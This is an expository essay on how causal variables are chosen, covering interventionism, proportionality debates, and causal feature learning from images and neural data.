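### Can experiments or simplicity break the tie?

Eberhardt considers whether interventions could identify the right variables. One experimenter can change X1 while holding X2 fixed, another can change S while holding D fixed, and each can find that the results fit their own model. Each experiment changes both variables in the other description, and both models predict its results correctly. We would already need to know which variables are the right ones to say which experimenter changed only one thing.

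Under some definitions of causation, whether one variable causes another also depends on the choice of variables. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Eberhardt quotes, defines X as a direct cause of Z with respect to a set of variables if some intervention on X changes Z while interventions hold the other variables in the set fixed. Suppose again that Y = X1 + noise. X2 is not a cause of Y in the set {X1, X2, Y}, but it is a direct cause in the set {S, X2, Y}, because raising X2 while holding S fixed requires lowering X1, which lowers Y.

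Eberhardt makes the generous assumption that the system reaches an equilibrium after every intervention, which is not guaranteed when there is feedback. He argues that if experiments fail to identify the variables even under this assumption, they will also fail for systems that diverge after an intervention.

In his later talk *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt made a related point using the total and the ratio of HDL and LDL. He said that arbitrary choices of variables produce correlated noise terms, so intervening on such a variable also means intervening on its noise term. That suggests preferring variables whose noise terms are uncorrelated. This criterion would rule out S and D when the variances are 1 and 4, but not when they are equal, and with normal variables another mixture always satisfies it.

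The other tie-breaker Eberhardt examines is a preference for simpler causal systems. It can separate descriptions that fit the data equally well, as the example of Y showed, but the result depends on which outcomes the model includes. Suppose Y = X1 + noise and a second outcome is Z = S + noise. The X1 and X2 description needs one arrow into Y and two into Z, while the S and D description needs two into Y and one into Z, so both need three arrows and neither is simpler by this count.

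A preference for fewer arrows can also go too far. If Y = X1 + noise, a researcher could replace Y with Y − X1, which is just the noise. The three variables X1, X2 and Y − X1 are independent, so the graph has no arrows. In any linear model without loops and with independent noise terms, one can likewise replace each variable with its own noise term. The description with the fewest arrows is then one in which no variable causes another. Anyone who wanted to know how to change Y would reject this description, because they had already decided to keep Y as a variable.

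### Does it matter that we can't make some of the changes?

A natural objection is that we can actually change only some variables. Spirtes considers a strong version for the particles. To set Q1 to a chosen value without affecting Q2, someone has to move both particles at once, each by an amount that depends on where the other is. The particles are in different places, so a mechanism that did this reliably would seem to need a signal faster than light. Moving particle 1 alone needs no such signal. Spirtes grants that this might show P1 and P2 are the right variables in this case, since predictions about policies that nobody can reliably carry out are not very interesting.

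Even here, the asymmetry is smaller than it looks. Pushing particle 1 back by 2 and particle 2 forward by 1 lowers Q1 by 3 and leaves Q2 unchanged, wherever the particles started. Two people could agree on the pushes in advance and make them at the same time. The difficulty arises only when they want to set Q1 to a particular value, and even then they could measure the positions beforehand, because the particles don't move by themselves.

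Spirtes gives two reasons why the objection doesn't settle the general question. First, the standard account of interventions does not require that anyone carry them out deliberately, knowingly or reliably, so if the right change happens by coincidence, the prediction about its effects still applies. Second, when governments pass laws or doctors give drugs, they usually don't know which variable, if any, the action changes by itself. One drug might change only LDL, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL the same. For the second drug, total cholesterol and that difference would be the more natural variables.

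He also points out that many variables are not in separate places. GDP and inflation are properties of the same economy, and IQ and personality are properties of the same person, so the argument about signals doesn't apply to them.

Which variables people can change one at a time also depends on their equipment. A tap with two handles lets someone adjust the flow of hot water without changing the flow of cold. A tap with a single lever lets them adjust the total flow without changing the proportion of hot water. People who had used only two-handled taps and people who had used only single-lever taps would have different ideas of which variables can change one at a time, even though hot and cold water mix the same way in both.

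According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, critics make a similar complaint that theories defining causation in terms of manipulation tie it too closely to what humans can do. The complaint is weaker against someone who only wants a method for choosing variables. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, defends choices based on the limits of the available measurements, experimental data and modelling techniques. A doctor with two drugs has good reason to use variables that the drugs can change separately. But those variables are right for those two drugs, and a third drug might call for others.

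A better version of the objection would appeal to naturally occurring disturbances. Something might bump into particle 1 without affecting particle 2, but it would be a strange coincidence if a random event changed Q1 and left Q2 exactly as it was. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, use outside disturbances, or "shocks", to detect badly chosen variables. Like Spirtes, they hold that the quality of a variable depends on the set it belongs to. Total cholesterol is well defined when the only other variable is dairy consumption, which raises LDL, but ill defined in a set with Disease 1, which HDL causes.

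In the cholesterol example, a researcher records total cholesterol, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but not HDL or LDL. A standard algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes concludes that the diseases cause the total. If they did, the total would normally have some random variation of its own. It has none, because every shock that changes the total acts through HDL or LDL and so also affects one of the diseases. Independencies between the variables don't reveal this, but a statistical technique called independent component analysis can, by separating the shocks and showing which variables each one affects.

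Casini and colleagues assume that the underlying system contains variables with independent shocks, so their method looks for signs of such variables but doesn't show that they must exist. It also requires data that are not normally distributed. With normal data, the shocks behind X1 and X2 are as hard to tell apart from mixtures of those shocks as X1 and X2 are from S and D.

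## By what standards is one choice of variables better than another?

When data and experiments fit two sets of variables equally well, a researcher needs some other reason to prefer one. Woodward starts from the purpose of the inquiry. First decide what the variables are for, then work out which features help. His purpose is to represent and explain causes, as opposed to, for example, making forecasts. Rice counts seven criteria in his account:

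| Criterion | Meets it | Falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear what changing the variable would mean | The dose of a drug | Race, since people disagree about what changing it would involve |
| Changing the variable has unambiguous effects | LDL, in the cholesterol model | Total cholesterol |
| Each variable can change while the others stay fixed | HDL and LDL | HDL, LDL and their total |
| The causal Markov condition holds | The positions of two particles | Two mixtures of those positions |
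| Causes come close to determining their effects | A switch, for whether a lamp is lit | The time of day, for whether a lamp is lit |
| The relation survives changes in circumstances | Tyre pressure, for how bumpy a ride is | A ringing bell, for whether people leave a building |
| The graph shows the real dependencies | Exact age, with height and vocabulary | Age as "under ten" or "ten and over", which adds a false arrow |

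Woodward thinks our aims matter mainly when we decide what kind of knowledge we want and about which system. After that, the system determines which variables provide that knowledge. A researcher who wants only to forecast sales and one who wants to know how to raise them may choose different variables without disagreeing about causes, because the forecaster isn't making any causal claims.

Much of the table depends on facts about the world, such as whether two mixtures of LDL and HDL have different effects on the heart, and not on anyone's interests. Some of it follows from definitions, which make it impossible to change total cholesterol while holding HDL and LDL fixed. Aims matter more for the criterion about changing circumstances, because someone has to decide which changes count. For a doctor who treats only adults, a drug that works in adults but not in infants has a stable effect.

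Woodward also sees good reason to prefer variables that people can measure and manipulate. He points out that physics often explains which variables these are. For example, the pressure of a gas lasts long enough for creatures of our size to measure and change it, while most other quantities one could define from the motion of the molecules do not.

Rice accepts Woodward's criteria for causal models but objects that scientists build models for many other purposes, which the criteria don't help with. He also warns against concluding that successful variables are the natural ones. The philosopher Robert Batterman draws this conclusion about certain medium-scale quantities in physics, from a theorem that links a material's fluctuations to its response to disturbance. Rice replies that most sciences have no such theorem, and that researchers outside physics use the same averaging techniques without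 one. These researchers can usually claim only that their variables are the best of those they could have used.

### Red or scarlet?

None of the seven criteria directly covers how much detail a description of a cause should include. In other papers, Woodward discusses a standard for this called proportionality, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. Under this standard, a description of a cause should include the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

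Yablo imagined a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet square and she pecks. The square is both red and scarlet, but "scarlet" seems too specific to explain why she pecks, because she would have pecked at a crimson square too.

Under Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, X causes Y if there are circumstances in which an intervention on X would change Y. McDonald points out in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that this test doesn't distinguish red from scarlet as causes. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a square whenever it is red, and only then. One variable records whether the square is red, and another records its exact shade. Changing the square from not red to red makes the pigeon peck, and so does changing it from taupe to scarlet, so both variables are causes of pecking. But only the first variable is proportional to pecking. Every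 change in it changes whether the pigeon pecks, while some changes in shade, such as taupe to cyan, make no difference.

The right amount of detail depends on the effect. If the pigeon pecked harder at brighter reds, we would need to know the shade to explain how hard she pecked.

Philosophers care about proportionality because it might justify explanations in psychology or economics that leave out the physics. If many brain states would have led a man to commit the same crime, his anger may explain the crime better than a list of which neurons fired.

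### Too little abstraction or too much

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that proportionality cannot do this job. The comparison between red and scarlet is incomplete until we say what the alternatives are. The natural alternative to "red" is "not red". But suppose we use a variable whose only values are "scarlet" and "cyan". It matches the pigeon's behaviour perfectly, since she pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so by Woodward's definition it is just as proportional as the red-or-not variable.

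The same trick works for any event. If a variable's two values are the exact state of affairs that led to the event and an equally exact state that would have prevented it, the variable is proportional, however much irrelevant detail those states include.

The scarlet-or-cyan variable ignores most colours, so Franklin-Hall considers an extra requirement, that a variable cover all the ways in which the effect might come about. The red-or-not variable is then better than the scarlet-or-cyan one. But if the pigeon would also peck when someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, a variable with the values "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these" would cover more possibilities and be better still. By the same reasoning, an ecologist could no longer explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The best explanation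 would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake.

Stability might bring the explanation back to a sensible level. The link between red targets and pecking depends on enough light and intact nerves from the pigeon's eyes. The link between the long list and pecking depends on those conditions and also on whatever food, tickling and stimulation need to work. So the long list is less stable, and a balance between coverage and stability might favour "red".

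Franklin-Hall answers by building the conditions into the variable. Its first value is now "a red target with enough light and intact nerves, or food with whatever it needs to work", and so on. This variable is proportional to pecking, covers every possibility, and keeps its relation to pecking whatever the background conditions. But it is useless, because it amounts to "circumstances in which the pigeon would peck". Franklin-Hall compares it to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue".

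She concludes that interventionism needs limits on what may count as a variable, since at present anything that can take two values will do. One option is to admit only variables that stand for natural properties, in some metaphysical sense. She is wary of this because philosophers would probably identify natural properties by looking at which ones scientists use, which would make it circular to justify scientists' choices that way. Another option, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already control. This would favour psychological explanations, because we can change someone's behaviour much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. It is less clear what this implies for the pigeon.

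### What could have happened instead?

McDonald replies that the definition of proportionality is fine as long as the variables are properly formed. A variable's values must be exclusive, so that it takes at most one at a time, and exhaustive, so that it always takes at least one. Franklin-Hall also uses "exhaustive", but to require that a variable cover every way of producing the effect. McDonald requires only that it cover every state the object itself could be in.

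A square can be beige, so "scarlet" and "cyan" are not exhaustive, whereas "red" and "not red" are. This rules out Franklin-Hall's first variable in ordinary circumstances, but not if the squares come from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. The two values are then exhaustive, and if the square had not been scarlet, the pigeon would not have pecked. McDonald concludes that which cause is proportional depends on the possibilities under consideration, which she calls the modal context.

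She uses this to answer the complaint that proportionality makes everyday causal claims false. For example, Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten it. The proportional cause therefore seems to be that he consumed hemlock, and "drinking hemlock killed him" seems to be false. Neil McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, regards the requirement that causes be proportional to their effects as a flaw, and warns against using it to defend the causal power of the mind.

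McDonald answers that someone who hears only that Socrates drank hemlock and died assumes the alternative was not drinking it, so the claim that drinking it caused his death is proportional. If his jailer was going to give him either hemlock leaves or a hemlock drink, the proportional cause is that he consumed hemlock. She thinks most people would agree once they knew about the jailer.

This deals with the scarlet-or-cyan variable, but it means that proportionality selects the right level of detail only after someone has decided what could have happened instead. McDonald relies on the conventions of conversation to settle that, and a scientist working from a table of data has no conversation to go by.

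The reply is weaker against the long list. McDonald requires a variable's values to be exclusive, so things that can happen together belong in separate variables. Someone can show the pigeon a red square and tickle her at the same time, so "red" and "tickled" should not be values of one variable. Woodward, who has since accepted that his original wording of proportionality was inadequate, makes a similar point about Franklin-Hall's example. But the values of Franklin-Hall's variable are "at least one of these things happens" and "none of them happens", which are exclusive and exhaustive. To rule out this variable, McDonald needs her further assumption that a variable's values are properties of a single type, such as colours. That assumption is reasonable, but it is the kind of limit that Franklin-Hall said was missing, and someone still has to say which properties form a type.

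Woodward's revised account treats proportionality as a matter of degree and adds a second condition, conditional irrelevance. For example, once we know whether the square is red, changes in its shade make no difference to whether the pigeon pecks, so we lose nothing by ignoring the shade. This condition is easier to test than proportionality, because an experimenter can vary the shade while keeping the square red, but it applies only to details that someone has already thought to record.

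Whether something is a cause can depend on which possibilities we consider. In an example from McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a train approaches a junction where either track leads to the station. Someone pulls a lever that sends it down the right-hand track, and it arrives. If only one train is possible, "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" exclude each other, so they belong in one variable and the lever is not a cause of the arrival. If a second train is possible, both tracks could be occupied at once, so each gets its own variable and the lever is a cause. Most people would say that the lever didn't cause the arrival, which suggests that they are assuming one train.

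Some philosophers add that a model should include only serious possibilities. This rule stops us from saying that the Queen killed someone's plants by failing to water them. But McDonald notes that if people decide which possibilities are serious, then what caused a particular event depends partly on people. Anyone who wants such causes to be independent of us needs a different basis for the rule.

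### Apples or no painkiller

Variables defined by long "or" statements cause problems for interventionism even when nobody uses them to explain anything. Hoffmann-Kolss (2023) shows this in *What Can Causal Powers Do for Interventionism?* with the example of a woman who has a headache and is allergic to apples. To test whether the headache causes rashes, an experimenter gives her a painkiller and watches her skin. To count as an intervention on the headache, the painkiller must not be correlated with any other cause of rashes that bypasses the headache. Giving it to her with apple juice, for instance, would spoil the test because her allergy could cause a rash.

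We can define a variable that is 1 if she eats apples or takes no painkiller, and 0 otherwise. This variable is a cause of rashes by Woodward's test. If she has taken a painkiller and eaten no apples, its value is 0, and giving her an apple changes it to 1 and brings on a rash. But the painkiller is correlated with this variable by definition, so giving her the painkiller is not an intervention on the headache. We can construct a similar variable for any other way of changing the headache. So no intervention on the headache is possible, and the headache cannot cause rashes, whatever the medical facts.

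If we ignored correlations that hold only by definition, the experimenter would have to treat the new variable like any other cause of rashes and hold it fixed. Before the test, the subject has taken no painkiller, so the variable's value is 1. Once she takes one, the only way to keep the value at 1 is to feed her an apple. She comes out in a rash, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that curing headaches causes rashes.

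Banning every variable defined with an "or" would exclude useful ones. A doctor would want the variable "eats apples or apple products", which covers juice, pie, ice cream and apple dishes not yet invented. Hoffmann-Kolss instead proposes checking whether the alternatives share a relevant causal power. Apples and apple pie can both cause a rash in people with this allergy. Eating an apple and not taking a painkiller share no such power, so an experimenter may ignore the variable that combines them.

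This works for the headache, but it may not exclude Franklin-Hall's long list. Red squares, food and tickling all have the power to make the pigeon peck. To separate them, we would have to distinguish powers by how they work, for example by whether they act through the eyes or the skin. The solution also requires some prior causal knowledge. A doctor who knows that something in apples causes the rash can group apple dishes together, but a researcher still looking for the cause cannot use the same test.

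### Is "X causes Y" relative to a set of variables?

A related dispute is whether a causal claim can be true or false before someone has chosen the variables. In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward defined both direct and contributing causes relative to a set of variables. X is a contributing cause of Y relative to that set if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X changes Y when the variables off that chain are held fixed.

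This matters when two influences cancel, as in the earlier example where each unit of A lowers C directly by 6 and raises it by 6 through B. In a set containing only A and C, no intervention on A changes C, so A does not cause C. If the set also contains B, one can hold B fixed and raise A by 1. C then falls by 6, so A causes C. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected in 2007 that Woodward had made causation depend on who chooses the variables.

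Woodward replied in 2008 that X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if X is a contributing cause of Y relative to some set of variables, known or unknown. On this definition, A causes C even if nobody has heard of B. The choice of variables affects which causal facts a model can represent, but doesn't change those facts.

He had to keep the definition of a direct cause relative to a set of variables. In the gas grill, the knob is a direct cause of the flame if the set leaves out the gas level. If that made it a direct cause in every set, a graph that included the gas level would also need an arrow directly from the knob to the flame. That graph would wrongly imply that turning the knob could change the flame while the gas level stayed the same.

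The philosopher Veli-Pekka Parkkinen argued in 2022 that Woodward should have kept his original definition. Interventionism ties causal knowledge to knowledge of how to change things. On the 2008 definition, someone could correctly believe that A causes C but not know how to use A to change C, because they don't know about B. Such cases may not be rare, since cancellation is common in self-regulating systems. Exercise warms the body but also makes it sweat, which cools it, and over time the two effects largely cancel.

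Parkkinen also doubts that there is a complete set of causal facts for Woodward's models to represent. An intervention comes from outside the system it changes, and nothing is outside the universe. In his view, causal claims make sense only once someone has drawn a boundary around part of the world. The person asking chooses the boundary, but once it is drawn, the facts about what would change what are as objective as any others.

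For A, B and C, the two sides would predict the same result for every experiment, so they mostly disagree about how to use the word "cause". Woodward's 2008 definition has a bigger problem if any variables are allowed. Suppose again that Y = X1 + noise and S = X1 + X2. X2 has nothing to do with Y, yet it counts as a direct cause of Y in the set {S, X2, Y}. The 2008 definition therefore makes it a cause of Y in general, not only relative to that set. X2 could be almost anything, so almost anything would count as a cause of Y.

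If causal claims are relative to a set of variables, the problem is less serious. X2 does cause Y relative to a set that includes S, because raising X2 while keeping S fixed lowers Y. But then the definition of a cause gives us no reason to use X1 rather than S.

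## How can causal variables be built from raw measurements?

Suppose again that Y = X1 + noise. One researcher describes the system by X1 and X2, and another describes it by X2 and S = X1 + X2. Both descriptions cover the same possible states. For example, the state with X1 = 2 and X2 = 3 is the state with S = 5 and X2 = 3. If the second researcher puts the system into each state in turn and groups the states that have the same effect on Y, each group will contain all the states with one particular value of X1. She could then define a new variable whose value is the group, which would be X1 with its values relabeled.

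Causal feature learning builds causal variables from raw data when nobody has proposed any yet. Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt developed it at the California Institute of Technology in the mid-2010s. The method starts with a set of detailed states and an effect, and groups the states by what happens to the effect when someone brings each state about.

### From pixels to a behaviour

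Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, start with an image I and a behaviour T, which is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour might be a person pressing a button or a neuron firing. The micro-variables are the pixels, each black or white. Even a 10-by-10 image has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30.

Hidden causes produce the image, and some may also affect the behaviour by another route. The paper's main example has two hidden causes, each on half the time. The first puts a vertical bar in the image and also makes the behaviour more likely, but not through the image. The second puts a horizontal bar in the image, and that bar itself makes the behaviour more likely. In his doctoral thesis, *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, Chalupka (2017) suggests thinking of the first hidden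 cause as a nearby tree, which puts a vertical line in what an animal sees and might also affect the animal through, for example, the tree's smell.

Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but only the horizontal one causes it. To distinguish causes from mere predictors, Chalupka and his colleagues define a manipulation of the whole image, written man(I = i). It replaces the image with image i and leaves the hidden causes as they were, just as drawing a vertical line on a photograph doesn't change whether there was a tree in the scene.

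With h standing for the state of the hidden causes, the chance of the behaviour when someone merely sees image i is

P(T = 1 | I = i) = Σ_h P(T = 1 | i, h) × P(h | i)

and the chance when someone puts image i there is

P(T = 1 | man(I = i)) = Σ_h P(T = 1 | i, h) × P(h).

The formulas differ only in the last term, because an image is evidence about the hidden causes when it occurs naturally but not when an experimenter has put it there.

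Manipulating the whole image also avoids the question of which other variables to hold fixed, because the experimenter sets every pixel.

### Two ways to group the images

Suppose the behaviour has the following chances. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Image | First hidden cause | Chance of behaviour when seen | Chance when someone puts the image there |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | off | 0.1 | 0.25 |
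| Vertical bar only | on | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | off | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | on | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The last column follows from the one before it. Whichever image an experimenter shows the animal, the tree is there half the time. For an image with no bars or only a vertical bar, the chance is 0.1 without the tree and 0.4 with it, which averages to 0.25. For either kind of image with a horizontal bar, the two chances are 0.5 and 0.8, which average to 0.65.

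The observational partition groups images that give the behaviour the same probability when merely observed. Here it has four cells, one for each row. The causal partition groups images that give the behaviour the same probability when someone sets the image. It has two cells: images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt define the "visual cause", C, of the behaviour as the variable whose value is the causal cell the image belongs to. In the example, C is 1 if the image contains a horizontal bar and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to think of bars beforehand, because an algorithm that could test every image would put all those with a horizontal bar in one cell, wherever the bar was and whatever else the image contained.

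Every image in a cell of the causal partition has the same effect on T, so no state of C can be ambiguous with respect to T. In the first cholesterol example of Spirtes and Scheines, every mixture of HDL and LDL has a different effect on the heart, so the causal partition separates them and total cholesterol can't be the macro-variable. In their second example, the two mixtures that make up a medium total have the same effect, so the partition merges them and the macro-variable is total cholesterol. If the effect is Disease 1, which only HDL influences, the partition has two cells, high and low HDL. Chalupka accepts that the macro-variables depend on the chosen effect and rejects a single true taxonomy of variables.

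The partition also meets Yablo's standard of proportionality, but Franklin-Hall's objection to that standard applies here too. If we partitioned every circumstance that Yablo's pigeon could be in, not just the colours she sees, the cells would be "circumstances in which she would peck" and "circumstances in which she wouldn't". The variable C is always defined by the effect in this way, since its value amounts to the probability of the effect.

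C can explain the behaviour because it is also a function of the pixels. "The image contains a horizontal bar" explains the behaviour and lets us predict the effect of untested images, whereas "the image makes the behaviour likely" does not explain it. The cells are therefore useful to the extent that someone can find a rule for assigning new images to them.

### What predicts the behaviour without causing it?

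The observational partition separates some images that the causal partition groups together. Among images without a horizontal bar, the probability of the behaviour is 0.4 when there is a vertical bar and 0.1 when there isn't. Chalupka and his colleagues capture such differences in a second macro-variable, the spurious correlate S, which numbers the observational cells inside each causal cell. Here, S can record whether there is a vertical bar.

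By their Complete Macro-variable Description Theorem, C and S together predict the behaviour as well as the whole image does, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). Any other variable X that predicts it equally well has at least as much entropy as C and S together, where entropy is the average amount of information needed to specify a variable's value. Here the four kinds of image are equally common, so C and S have a joint entropy of 2 bits, the information in two fair coin tosses. A variable that also recorded the positions of the bars would have higher entropy.

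The proof uses the fact that each pair of values of C and S corresponds to exactly one observational cell, and so to exactly one value of P(T | I). Since X determines P(T | I), it also determines C and S, so it must contain at least as much information as C and S together.

The definition doesn't fix the order in which S numbers the cells. S could be 1 when the image has a vertical bar and 0 when it doesn't, or it could be 1 when the image has both bars or neither and 0 when it has only one. The second numbering is like the variable M, which recorded whether A and B matched. The choice matters because Chalupka and his colleagues define do(C = 1) as a change to the image that alters C and leaves S alone. Starting from an image with no bars, the first numbering requires adding a horizontal bar, and the second requires adding both bars. The behaviour has a 0.65 chance either way, because that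 chance depends only on C, but the choice would affect anything else in the scene that responded to vertical bars.

S also doesn't always capture all the information that is merely correlational. Suppose an image can only be all black or all white, and a hidden cause, on half the time, makes it black in 80% of cases when on and 20% when off. The behaviour has the same chances as before, with black in place of the horizontal bar. Its chance is then 0.74 when we see black and 0.16 when we see white, but 0.65 and 0.25 when someone sets the colour. Both partitions have the same two cells, black and white, so S carries no information, yet C predicts the behaviour better than it influences it. These numbers are again invented, but Chalupka and his colleagues describe the same structure and conclude that their definitions can't always separate causal from non-causal information.

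The observational partition comes from computational mechanics, a theory that the physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set out in 2001. It summarises a system by grouping the conditions that give the same probabilities for what follows. Chalupka says his definition of an observational cell is equivalent to one in Shalizi's dissertation. Computational mechanics uses only conditional probabilities, while causal feature learning also accounts for hidden common causes and interventions. Without hidden common causes, the observational and causal partitions are the same.

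### Can observation replace most of the experiments?

A researcher can estimate the observational partition from existing records, but the causal partition depends on the effects of interventions, and nobody can test 10^30 images. Chalupka and his colleagues address this problem with the Causal Coarsening Theorem, which states that the causal partition is almost always a coarsening of the observational partition. This means that we can produce the causal partition by merging observational cells, without splitting any.

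If so, all the images in an observational cell have the same causal effect, and testing one image from each cell is enough. In the bars example, a researcher would show the animal one image from each of the four cells, many times each, and find chances of about 0.25, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.65. She would then merge the first two cells and the last two, label every image in her records with its causal cell, and train a neural network on the labels to classify new images.

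But an observational cell can mix images with different effects. Suppose the observed chance of the behaviour for images with only a horizontal bar is 0.4 instead of 0.5. This matches the chance for images with only a vertical bar, so the two kinds share a cell and the observational partition now has three cells. The causal probability is still 0.25 for an image with only a vertical bar and 0.6, the average of 0.4 and 0.8, for one with only a horizontal bar. A researcher who tested one image and assumed the whole cell had the same effect would be badly wrong about the other kind.

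The theorem's "almost always" is supposed to exclude such ties as coincidences. Whether it does depends on what we hold fixed, which differs between the published versions.

| What is held fixed | Is the causal partition almost always a coarsening of the observational one? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, but trivially |
| The observational partition | No, if any cell contains two or more images |
| The causal partition and the confounding partition | Yes |

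In the original paper, the theorem fixes the observational partition and considers all the probability distributions that produce it. Its proof borrows a technique that Christopher Meek used in 1995 to show that almost all distributions are faithful to their causal graph. Two images with different causal effects can share an observational cell only if the probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation, and such an equation is true only of a set of measure zero unless it is true of every distribution. But if the fixed partition puts the two images in one cell, every distribution under consideration satisfies that equation. The images have equal causal effects only if a further equation also holds, and almost none of these distributions satisfy it. So this version of the theorem fails whenever two images share a cell, which is the only case in which it would save experiments.

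The polynomial argument works if we hold nothing fixed. But then ties of any kind almost never occur, so almost every distribution puts each image in its own observational cell. Every partition is a coarsening of that one, so the theorem wouldn't help and the researcher would have to test every image. When Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt restated the result in a 2016 paper on the climate, they said that the causal partition is "almost always" a coarsening of the observational one but didn't say what they were holding fixed.

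The version in Chalupka's thesis fixes the causal partition and what he calls the confounding partition, which groups images that are equally probable in every state of the hidden causes. He thanks the philosopher Jiji Zhang for finding an error in an earlier version. This theorem holds, and the reason is fairly simple. Take two images with different causal effects, and let only the probabilities of the hidden states vary. A tie between the images is again a polynomial equation, so either it holds whatever those probabilities are or it almost never holds. Suppose it always held. Then it would hold when one hidden state is nearly certain, and in that case seeing an image and setting it come to the same thing. The two images would have to give the behaviour the same chance in that hidden state, and by the same reasoning in every other. But then their causal effects would be equal, and we assumed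 they weren't. (This requires that each image can occur in every hidden state. In the bars example it can't, and a tie there disappears only if we change the chances of the behaviour.)

The corrected theorem takes the causal and confounding partitions as given and describes the observational partition to expect. But a researcher has the observational partition and wants the causal one. If two images fall in the same observational class, there are two possible explanations. The images may be interchangeable, meaning that they are equally probable in every hidden state and have the same effect in each. Or different probabilities may happen to average out to the same number.

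Chalupka assumes that the second possibility does not occur. He admits that measure theory doesn't justify this, since exact interchangeability also has measure zero. In fact, with one hidden cause that is either on or off, interchangeability requires four equations to hold, while a coincidental tie requires only one. He treats the tie as a coincidence and interchangeability as normal because he takes it as given that causal macro-variables exist in nature. In a talk presenting the theorem, Eberhardt listed a "technical assumption about the nature of confounding" among its conditions.

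This is a reasonable assumption for many systems, and it lets the method find macro-variables where they exist, but the method can't provide evidence that they do. As with faithfulness, real probabilities need not be random, and near ties cause trouble as well as exact ones. If one kind of image gave 0.40 and another gave 0.41, a researcher with a few hundred records of each would put them in the same cell. An easy precaution is to test several dissimilar images from each cell instead of just one. In the example with the tie, testing one image with each kind of bar would have revealed the problem.

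### Changing a picture as little as possible

Chalupka and his colleagues tested the method on images in two experiments. In both, they trained a "manipulator", which searches for the image most similar to a given one that has a different causal effect. A manipulator that works is good evidence that the network has found the right variable, because if the network relied on vertical bars, the manipulator would change the wrong feature.

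The first experiment used simulated data from the bars example, with about 3% of the pixels filled in at random. The researchers used the coarsening theorem to label the images, trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and had the manipulator alter images to switch the behaviour on or off. They then checked each altered image against the simulation, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the manipulator was adding and removing horizontal bars without changing the vertical ones.

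The network failed often at first because it had been trained only on naturally occurring images, though these were correctly labelled. The altered images were unlike them, and the network misclassified many until the researchers tested them and supplied the right labels. Someone could therefore know the causal cell of every recorded image without knowing where the boundaries between the cells lie.

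In the second experiment, the images were handwritten digits and the behaviour was a person's judgement, such as whether the image contains a 7. The data were already experimental because people had been shown the digits and then labelled them, so no coarsening was necessary. The researchers trained ten manipulators, one for each digit, and each altered 1,000 images so that they would start or stop looking like its digit. Five online workers judged each of the 10,000 altered images, and the researchers used the majority judgement. The error again fell from round to round, but the alterations grew larger. Changing a few pixels could make the network classify a 9 as a 0, while people's judgements changed only when whole strokes did.

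### When the effect is raw data too

In these experiments, someone had already decided what the effect was. A neuroscientist who records hundreds of neurons while showing a patient pictures has raw data for both the cause and the effect, and doesn't know which firing patterns matter. In 2016 Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt extended the method to such cases. They still partition the causes, but now put two in the same cell if they give every detailed effect the same probability. They also partition the effects, putting two in the same cell if they are equally probable under every intervention on the cause.

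Chalupka illustrates this with an imaginary study of colour and skin conductance, which rises when people are aroused. In the simulation, reddish surroundings raise conductance and other colours lower it. Latitude is a hidden common cause. People in warm climates have higher conductance and also tend to live among warmer colours. The colours are hues on a circle from 0 to 360 degrees, and red lies on both sides of zero. The algorithm has five steps:

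1. Estimate from observational data how probable each level of conductance is, given each hue. Chalupka uses a neural network.
2. Group hues that give similar probabilities, and group levels of conductance that have similar probabilities across the hues. Ask for more groups than seem necessary.
3. Merge groups whose probabilities differ by less than a chosen threshold.
4. Set the hue to one value from each remaining group, and record what happens.
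5. Merge the groups whose chosen hues had similar effects.

The observational partition of the hues has four cells of 90 degrees each, in which the chance of above-average conductance is 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5. Chalupka picked one hue from each cell and simulated 25 trials with each. Conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 of the trials, so the first and last cells merge, as do the middle two, leaving only red and not red. The difference between the first two cells and the last two, roughly "warm" against "cool", disappears because it was due to latitude. A hundred trials were enough even though hue is continuous.

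They were enough because the simulation had four sharply separated cells. When Chalupka instead asked for six groups on each side and let the algorithm merge them, it recovered four groups of hues, with one boundary slightly misplaced, and the two groups of conductance levels, with a small third group where they meet. If the cells were less distinct, the result would depend more on the threshold in step 3, which the theory does not specify.

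The definition puts two effects in the same cell only if they are equally probable under every intervention. Suppose one pattern of firing has a probability of 0.2 under one stimulus and 0.4 under another, and a second pattern has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The first is twice as likely as the second under both stimuli, so knowing which one occurred gives no information about the stimulus, yet the definition puts them in different cells. Chalupka's algorithm removes such differences by rescaling the probabilities before merging groups of effects.

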